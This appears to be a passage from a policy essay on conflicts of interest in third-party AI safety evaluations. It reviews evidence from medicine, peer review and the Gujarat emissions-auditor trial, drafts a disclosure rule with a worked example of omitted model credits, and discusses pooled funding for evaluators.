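Other experiments on doctors found that disclosure had little or no effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug. Disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they considered the results, although they were more critical when the outcome was positive. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug company representatives, or money from the companies, found the trial more credible, so readers' own ties may affect how they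 judge a report. This could matter for AI because many people qualified to read an evaluation have worked for a developer or hope to.

These doctors were all reading for an experiment, with no patient to treat. Journal reviewers offer a better test because they give their opinions as part of their normal work. In 2011, Lippert, Callaham and Lo surveyed reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Their paper, *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, noted that no one had studied how reviewers actually use authors' disclosures. Callaham later joined a large experiment at the same journal.

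John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) reported that experiment in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*. For three and a half years, they randomly decided which of the journal's reviewers would see the authors' full disclosures before judging a manuscript. The experiment covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average overall score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. When the authors had conflicts to declare, reviewers who saw the disclosures gave slightly higher scores, not lower ones (2.96 versus 2.85), but the difference was not statistically significant.

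This is probably the strongest evidence that disclosure can fail with expert readers, since the sample was large and the decisions were real. The reviewers weren't necessarily careless. They had the whole manuscript and may have thought they could judge it on its merits, which many readers of an AI evaluation can't do.

Patients seem to react to disclosure as little as the reviewers did. For *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (2019), Rose, Sah and colleagues sent some Cleveland Clinic patients a letter before an appointment about their doctors' payments from industry. Those who received it knew more about the payments, but they trusted their doctors just as much and were no more likely to miss the appointment.

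Disclosure has a different effect in advertising. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) combined dozens of experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that labels such as "sponsored" made people more likely to recognise advertising and less likely to find it credible. Labels may work better there because they tell readers that what they took for an article or a personal opinion is an advertisement. A reader who had assumed that an AI evaluator was independent might react the same way to learning that the developer had paid for the report.

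### Can disclosure make the adviser worse?

Disclosure also affects the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely before sending the guessers a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The rest earned more when it was high, and in half of those cases the guesser knew about this incentive.

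Advisers who were paid more for accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who were paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than guessers who weren't told, while their advisers earned more.

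Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel that disclosure has made it fair to favor their own interests, which psychologists call moral licensing. An evaluator who thought this way might write a more generous conclusion because they had already stated on the first page who paid for the report.

In one experiment in Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), people chose between two prize draws after hearing from an adviser who would earn a bonus if they picked the worse one. When the adviser disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing would have denied the adviser the bonus or seemed like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change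 their minds later.

Later laboratory work suggests that these harms depend on the circumstances. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, confirmed that disclosure could make inexperienced advisers more biased, but the effect faded once advisers had gained experience and had a reputation to protect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*, found no harm. Their advisers lied about equally often with and without disclosure, and disclosure did not make them consider lying more acceptable.

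Disclosure can also discourage people from forming the tie. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and so gave better advice. The coin experiment couldn't have shown this, because its advisers had no choice about how they were paid.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory points to the same effect. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, studied a Massachusetts law that made drug companies report their payments to doctors. Doctors prescribed fewer expensive branded drugs after the law took effect. The change began before the state published any names, so patients reading the disclosures can't have caused it. The doctors apparently changed their behaviour because they expected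 people to find out about the payments.

### Changing the incentive in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat made its most polluting factories hire private auditors to measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator knew this because its scheme required it, and it had limited how many years an auditor could keep the same client.

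Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one, factories went on hiring auditors as before. In the other:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- a central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit
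- other inspectors repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, without warning the auditor
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, while the researchers' own measurements found that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

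The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly under the new terms, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters, who had the most reason to fear the regulator.

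The trial took place in the field and measured actual chimney emissions, so it is much stronger evidence about auditors than guesses about jars of coins. But it changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. It also didn't test disclosure directly, though everyone already knew who paid the auditors under the old system, and that knowledge hadn't kept them honest.

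### What might carry over to AI evaluations

None of these experiments used an AI evaluation, so the effect of disclosure on readers of AI safety reports, or on the evaluators who write them, still has to be inferred. Some of the results seem more likely than others to apply to AI evaluations.

The social pressure that Sah and colleagues found probably won't be a serious problem. A hospital manager usually reads an evaluation in private, can reconsider later and may never meet the evaluator. The manager would also often learn about the tie from the developer rather than the evaluator, which reduced the pressure in the experiment.

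It is harder to say whether disclosing a tie would make evaluators feel freer to be lenient. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, this problem faded with experience and reputation, and evaluators work repeatedly under their own names. But reputation may restrain AI evaluators less, since their mistakes can stay hidden for years.

Disclosure looks most promising for ties that evaluators can avoid. A researcher who would have to declare shares in a developer may decide to sell them, and a consultancy may decline to evaluate clients it advises. An evaluator can't avoid needing access to the model, so disclosing that dependence would mainly inform readers.

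The journal experiment gives little reason to expect expert readers to make good use of a disclosure. But a regulator has more options than a reviewer who scores a manuscript. If an evaluator discloses that the developer could remove passages from its report, the regulator may be able to ask for the full version, repeat a test or send in another evaluator. Even readers who can't adjust their trust by the right amount can use a disclosure to decide what to check. Participants in the experiments gave verdicts, ratings and guesses, so the results provide little evidence about this use.

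It is hard even for an expert to adjust correctly for a tie. Suppose 80 of 100 models are safe enough to release and 20 are not. A careful evaluator approves 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. That is 72 safe models and 4 unsafe ones, so about 5% of the approved models are unsafe. If a tie makes the evaluator more lenient, so that it approves 40% of the unsafe models, it approves 72 safe models and 8 unsafe ones, and 10% of the approved models are unsafe.

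On the invented figures, a reader should be about twice as worried in the second case. But a reader can't learn from a disclosure that the developer paid for the evaluation whether the evaluator misses 20% or 40% of unsafe models. The repeat measurements in Gujarat showed how often auditors were wrong, and the planted test cases that Kalkar and colleagues suggest could do the same for AI evaluators.

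A tie should also affect how readers treat criticism. If Accenture reported a serious flaw in one of Anthropic's models, its commercial interest in selling Claude would be a reason to take the report more seriously. A reader who discounted every paid evaluation, as the doctors in Kesselheim's study did with company-funded trials, would give such a report too little weight.

Some proposals for pooled funding resemble the Gujarat scheme, but it would be hard to copy for AI. Inspectors can measure smoke again with the same instruments, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Random assignment also works best with many auditors, and few organisations can test a frontier model. Independent payment and surprise checks would be easier to copy, but the trial can't show how well they would work without random assignment.

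Testing disclosure itself would be much cheaper. Researchers could give hospital buyers, insurers and regulators the same evaluation, with some copies stating that the developer had paid for it and could remove passages. They could also vary whether the statement appeared beside the main finding or at the back, and whether the report was favourable. They should record how much people trusted the report and whether anyone asked to see the missing passages.

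## What would a disclosure rule say, and how should it treat a careless omission?

Until someone runs such an experiment, anyone drafting a disclosure rule for AI evaluations has to borrow from fields that already have one. *Giglio* supplies the principle that whoever presents a witness's testimony must disclose what their side promised the witness, including promises a colleague made without telling them. It doesn't supply thresholds, deadlines or forms.

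Two American health rules supply much of that detail. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, makes companies disclose the financial interests of the people who tested their products. Open Payments, a programme run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), publishes what drug and device makers give to doctors and teaching hospitals.

With their help, a rule for AI could read as follows. The figures are judgement calls, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

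1. A developer that cites an outside evaluation as evidence of safety publishes a statement of ties beside the finding. A regulator that relies on an evaluation against a developer gives that developer the same statement.
2. The statement covers the fee, other benefits worth more than $5,000 a year in total, and shares owned by the evaluator or anyone who worked on the evaluation. It also covers other business between the two organisations, and any term or understanding about access, drafts, publication, future work or jobs.
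3. It covers the two years before the work began, the work itself and the year after publication.
4. Before the work begins, the testers declare their interests and the developer searches its own records. Before publication, the evaluator checks the statement and a senior officer of the developer signs it as complete.
5. No payment may depend on the findings.
6. The developer corrects an omission within ten working days of discovering it. Until it does, it may not rely on the evaluation, however innocent the omission. If the omission was material, another evaluator must also check or repeat the affected work first.
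7. A developer or evaluator pays a fine only if it left out a tie knowingly or recklessly, or failed to correct an omission in time.

| Element | What *Giglio* and related cases supply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | The party offering the evidence, without waiting for a request | How it learns of ties that only the witness knows about |
| Which ties | "Any understanding or agreement", even an informal one | Thresholds, personal shareholdings, control over drafts |
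| Period | Promises made before the testimony | Rewards that nobody had mentioned until afterwards |
| Audience | The defence and the jury | The public, and how to protect trade secrets |
| Search | The office answers for all its lawyers, and for the police | How to carry out the search |
| Materiality | Whether the omission could have changed the verdict | A test for findings that lead to no verdict |
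| Fault | Irrelevant to whether a material omission undoes the result | When to impose a fine |
| Remedy | A new trial | Who can suspend a published finding |

### Who discloses, and what

The developer should publish the statement because it chose to use the finding and knows what it paid. The FDA divides the work similarly. eCFR's *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998) requires a company applying for approval of a drug or device to list every investigator whose study it relies on, including any it never hired. For each one who isn't an employee of the study's sponsor, the company must either certify that the person has no relevant interest or describe the interest and any steps taken to limit bias. The investigators must give the sponsor accurate information and promptly update it.

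The same division makes sense for AI because developers and testers each know things the other can't, such as what shares a tester's spouse owns or what contracts a developer's sales team has signed. It also avoids much of the constitutional difficulty of compelling nonprofit evaluators to speak.

The FDA rule covers four kinds of interest: payment that could be higher if the result is favourable, rights in the product such as a patent, shares in the sponsor, and other payments of more than $25,000. It also counts the interests of spouses and dependent children. Shares in a listed sponsor count only if they are worth more than $50,000, but shares in a privately held one always count because they have no public price.

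The $25,000 category leaves out the cost of the study itself, so a company need not disclose an ordinary fee for running a trial. Leaving out such fees would be a mistake for AI, where one developer's fee may be a large part of a small evaluator's income. The FDA's list also does not cover contract terms such as a right to review drafts or, as in the FrontierMath affair, access to the test's answers.

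Open Payments has a better definition of a benefit. eCFR's *Transparency Reports and Reporting of Physician Ownership or Investment Interests* (2013) defines a payment as a transfer of "anything of value", including services, stock options and money that a company sends through somebody else. Free use of a model would clearly qualify. But the programme at first exempted only items under $10, and only if a doctor's total for the year was $100 or less (the amounts have since risen with inflation). A limit that low would fill an evaluator's statement with small items such as meals, and readers might miss a consulting contract.

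Small evaluators could fairly object to the burden of these requirements, though the draft gives most of the work to the developer and each tester only has to fill in one form and keep it up to date. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly let a small IVO rely on written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of employing a compliance team. Charnock and colleagues suggest contract templates so that evaluators and developers don't have to draft each agreement from scratch, and a template could include a blank statement of ties.

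### When, and to whom

The testers should declare their interests before they start, while the evaluator can still replace someone. According to the FDA's guidance *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (2013), a sponsor must obtain this information before an investigator joins a study. But the FDA normally sees it only when the sponsor applies for approval, after the trial is over. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) recommended that sponsors submit it before the trial begins, but HHS OIG's *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Investigators' Financial Information* lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

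The FDA also counts interests that an investigator acquires in the year after the study. A similar rule for AI would help with the renewal problem. If a developer signed a $2 million consulting contract with its evaluator four months after a favourable report, the developer would have to add the contract to the statement, even if nobody had discussed it during the testing. People who had already bought the model might not see the update, but later readers would.

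Developers may object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help attackers. Fees are rarely sensitive, but a disclosure statement could reveal an unannounced model or partnership. Open Payments handles a similar problem by delaying publication. Companies report payments for research on a new product to CMS on the normal schedule, but CMS publishes them only after the FDA approves the product or four years have passed, whichever comes first.

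AI would need a much shorter delay, since Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. The problem should also be uncommon, because the duty begins only when the developer cites the evaluation, and by then the developer has usually announced the model.

Security is a good reason to remove dangerous details from a report, but not to hide the developer's power to remove them. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. The statement of ties could repeat that judgement in a sentence.

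A more serious worry is that some good testers would refuse to take part. Tech Policy Press notes that former employees of developers usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. A ban would exclude them, but disclosure lets them work if the evaluator manages the conflict. The public statement can say that one of five testers owns shares without naming that person, while the regulator receives the name.

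The FDA's experience suggests that few people would have much to declare. KFF Health News' *FDA Lax on Examining Potential Conflicts of Interest in Drug Trials* reports on a review of the agency's files, which found that only about 1% of investigators had disclosed an interest. But the FDA couldn't tell whether companies had reported on everybody, so the true share may have been higher. The share would probably be higher in AI, because the field is small and people move between developers and evaluators.

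### Searching the developer's own records

In *Giglio*, the U.S. Supreme Court left large offices to work out their own procedures for sharing what each lawyer knew. A developer could have one person check the names of the evaluator and its testers against the company's payments, sales contracts, free credits, investments, job offers and, if the company is privately held, its shareholder list. That person would also have to ask each department about informal promises, which no database would show.

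The search should cover affiliated companies and others that support the evaluation. In an example from the FDA's guidance, one company designs and runs a study, another funds it and a third supplies the product. All three count as sponsors, so an investigator's ties to any of them matter. The third company would not count if it were reimbursed for the product. An AI evaluation might similarly depend on a cloud company that provides free computing power and also owns part of the developer.

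Under the FDA rule, a company that can't obtain an investigator's information despite "due diligence" may say so and give the reason. The FDA explains the term as the activity expected from "a reasonable and prudent person", as quoted in Contract Pharma. It expects the information to be available in most cases, because investigators must provide it before they take part. Regulatory Focus' *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (2011) reported that, in an earlier draft, the FDA also expected sponsors to have certain financial data in their own records.

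This suggests that the excuse should cover only what a developer couldn't reasonably find out, and not a payment in its own accounts. A developer that has written three times to a former tester about their shares and received no answer has done what it reasonably can. Similarly, under Open Payments, a manufacturer need not report a doctor's ownership interest that it didn't know about, but it can be fined for leaving out a direct payment even if the omission was innocent.

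Both health rules require a signature from a responsible company official. An officer who reports to Open Payments attests that the information is complete "to the best of his or her knowledge and belief". Having to sign gives the officer a strong reason to ask questions. The signature should not protect the company if the officer asked and received a wrong answer, because Golden, the prosecutor at Giglio's trial, was in the same position.

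### A statement for one evaluation

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $400,000 to find out whether its new model can help someone break into computer networks. It also gives the evaluator $1 million in credits for using its models, of which the test needs only $200,000. The contract lets the developer review drafts. One of the five testers used to work for the developer and still owns shares in it. The statement could read:

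> The developer paid the evaluator $400,000 for this test. It also gave the evaluator free use of its models, worth $1 million at list prices. The test used about $200,000 of this. The evaluator may use the rest for other research, and the developer can't withdraw it. No payment depended on the findings. One of the five testers owns shares in the developer, and a tester with no shares repeated that person's work. The developer reviewed a draft and could remove only trade secrets and details useful to attackers. It removed two passages, neither of which the evaluator considers material to its conclusions. The two organisations have not discussed future work, and the developer has not discussed jobs with the testers. The developer has searched its records for the past two years and found no other ties.

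The $800,000 in unused credits is twice the fee. The credits may be worth less to the evaluator, which might have bought only $100,000 of the same service with its own money. But the list price is easy to look up, and a reader who knows how much the test used can make a rough allowance. It also matters that the developer can't withdraw the credits, because otherwise the evaluator would have had up to $800,000 at stake while writing the report.

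The evaluator could have avoided the paragraph about shares by choosing another tester. If nobody else had the right skills, having a colleague repeat the work was a reasonable precaution.

### How should the law treat the forgotten credits?

Now suppose the statement left out the credits. A team that supports outside researchers had granted them, the safety team never heard about them, and the officer signed in good faith. The evaluator did not read the statement before publication. Six months later, one of the evaluator's employees notices the mistake. By then a bank has bought the model, partly because of the report.

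Under Open Payments, a careless omission would lead to a fine. eCFR's *Penalties for failure to report* sets the original amounts, and an eCFR table lists the higher, inflation-adjusted amounts.

| | Unknowing omission | Knowing omission |
|---|---|---|
| Original fine for each item | $1,000 to $10,000 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Original yearly limit | $150,000 | $1 million |
| Adjusted fine for each item | $1,443 to $14,432 | $14,432 to $144,329 |
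| Adjusted yearly limit | $216,490 | $1,443,275 |

If the million dollars in credits counted as one item, the largest fine for an innocent omission would be $14,432, or about 1.4% of the credits' value. This seems fair to a company that made an honest mistake, but it gives a large developer little reason to build a good search system. However, a "knowing" omission includes one made in reckless disregard of the truth, so a developer that had never tried to find out what its other teams were giving evaluators might face a fine of up to $144,329. To set the fine, officials consider how long the omission lasted, the size of the payment, the company's culpability and how diligently it corrected the error.

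The fine doesn't help the bank, which still has a report it may have trusted too much. Open Payments handles corrections separately from fines. A company must submit a correction immediately after confirming an error, and CMS updates the public record at least once a year. With the 2025 data, CMS also published new and updated records going back to 2019, according to PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data*.

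Open Payments also gives doctors at least 45 days to check what companies have reported about them before publication. If a doctor disputes an entry and the two sides can't agree, CMS publishes the company's version and marks it as disputed. This review process is probably the most useful part of the system to copy. An evaluator that checked the developer's statement would probably notice a missing $1 million. The check works less well for a tie that both sides would prefer to hide.

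The FDA enforces its disclosure rule through its control over approval rather than through fines. It may refuse to consider an application that lacks the required information, unless the company certifies that it tried and failed to get it. If an investigator's interests raise a serious question about the data, the agency can audit the data, ask for further analysis or new independent studies, or refuse to rely on the study. It can take any of these steps whether or not the company was at fault.

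The FDA considers the size and nature of the interest, including how much its value might rise if the product wins approval. It also considers whether the study's design protected against bias, for example by using several investigators or having someone else measure the outcome. An AI regulator could treat the forgotten credits the same way. If a computer had recorded whether the model broke into each test network, repeating a sample of the attempts might be enough. If the conclusion depended mainly on the testers' opinion of how dangerous the model was, a new evaluation would be more appropriate.

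These powers help only if officials use them. According to KFF Health News, the inspector general's review found that FDA reviewers had not recorded examining the information in 31% of the applications with the required disclosures. In 20% of the cases where companies had disclosed significant conflicts, neither the companies nor the FDA did anything about them. This is good evidence for the objection that disclosure can take the place of stronger measures, by letting both the company that files the form and the official who stores it feel that they have dealt with the conflict.

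Under the draft rule, the evaluation loses its standing automatically. Once the developer discovered the mistake, it would have to stop citing the evaluation, correct the statement and tell the bank. It would then have to consider whether the omission was material. An omission should count as material if a reasonable reader who knew about the tie would have given the finding noticeably less weight or asked for more checks. This test fits better than the one in *Giglio*, which concerns the effect on a jury, because the readers of an evaluation never reach a joint verdict. The developer should have to show that the omission was not material, because it made the omission and has the records. As in *Kyles*, several small omissions should be considered together.

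Materiality would then determine only how much work somebody has to redo, whereas for prosecutors it determines what they must disclose in the first place. Because the statement also says that the developer found no other ties, leaving out the credits makes it false as well as incomplete, and the Supreme Court has always treated false testimony more strictly than silence.

Unused credits worth twice the fee would almost certainly be material, so another evaluator would have to check the work. Repeating all of it might cost another $400,000, about 28 times the largest Open Payments fine for an innocent omission. That is expensive for an honest mistake, but the developer would be paying for evidence it had already claimed to have. If it had instead forgotten to mention a $6,000 conference sponsorship, correcting the statement would probably be enough.

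| Approach | Does innocence help the developer? | What happens to the evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Payments | It lowers the fine | It stays in use; the developer corrects the payment record |
| FDA rule | Only if it tried and failed to get the information | The agency may audit it, ask for new work or refuse to rely on it |
| *Giglio* | Not for withheld evidence | It loses its effect if the omission was material |
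| Draft rule | It avoids a fine | It loses its standing until corrected and, if the omission was material, checked or repeated |

If a rule invalidated every evaluation with an undisclosed tie, a developer that disliked a critical report could deliberately omit a payment and then claim that the report no longer counted. The rule should therefore penalise only the party that failed to disclose. The developer could not use the favourable findings, but the bank, a regulator or a journalist could still cite the critical ones.

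If the tester had hidden the shares from everybody, the bank would be just as badly misled, so the developer should still lose the use of the finding for a time. But the developer should not pay a fine if it had asked the right questions, and it would be unfair to make it pay for the repeat work. Kalkar and colleagues would make an IVO pay for any reanalysis or extra testing when its conclusions lacked support. An evaluator could likewise pay for the repeat work when a tie was hidden, perhaps only up to the amount of its original fee so that one dishonest employee doesn't bankrupt a small firm.

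Where no statute gives the evaluation a legal advantage that an agency or court could withdraw, the evaluator's contract could let the developer cite the report only alongside a complete statement of the evaluator's ties. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. One such assumption could be that the statement of ties is accurate.

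### Paying evaluators from a pooled fund

Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. They also want standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check. Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for changing who pays, a pooled fund.

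The law would require developers to pay into the fund in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation their models needed. An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified. A separately governed administrator would manage the money and appoint a committee to assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan covering the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. The committee would check their competence, security and conflicts of interest before comparing prices.

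A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it could not choose a replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages, such as collecting the data and delivering the final report, without seeing the findings. It would reserve part of the money for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

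In the earlier example, the fund would pay the $400,000, and the evaluator would no longer need to please the developer to get next year's work. The developer would lose its contractual right to review drafts. It could respond to the final findings by fixing problems or explaining why it disagreed, and a panel of other evaluators would consider any technical dispute. The reserve could pay to repeat the test. Disclosure alone would do none of this. The Gujarat trial gives some reason to think that assigning and paying auditors independently can make them more honest.

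The tester would still own the shares, and the credits would remain a problem unless the law barred developers from giving evaluators benefits outside the fund. The committee could deal with these ties only if it knew about them, so it would need much the same declarations as the draft rule requires. Its members would also have to disclose their own conflicts, as Kalkar and colleagues propose.

The plan also depends on legislation and on institutions that mostly don't exist yet, as its proponents acknowledge. Its precedents are only partly reassuring. The American body that oversees company auditors collects compulsory fees, but these pay for the oversight, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Drug companies' fees likewise support the FDA's own reviews. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for the board that hears appeals against its decisions on users' posts, and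 gave separate trustees a say in removing board members. That protects the members from some pressure, but the board still needs Meta to add money from time to time.

A voluntary fund could start sooner. In 2025, Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. Even $10 million would pay for 25 evaluations at $400,000 each. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, but a company that disliked the results could stop contributing.

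Either kind of fund could make its administrator every evaluator's most important customer. If the administrator came under political pressure to find models safe, or to find them dangerous, evaluators would have a reason to comply. Publishing the assignments and the reasons for them would make such bias easier to notice. Kalkar and colleagues leave political and ideological conflicts for further research.

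A legislature could adopt both the fund and the draft rule. Developers and evaluators could begin publishing statements of ties under their existing contracts, amending any confidentiality clauses that prevent it. A compulsory fund would first need a law, an administrator and enough qualified evaluators to make the assignments meaningful.
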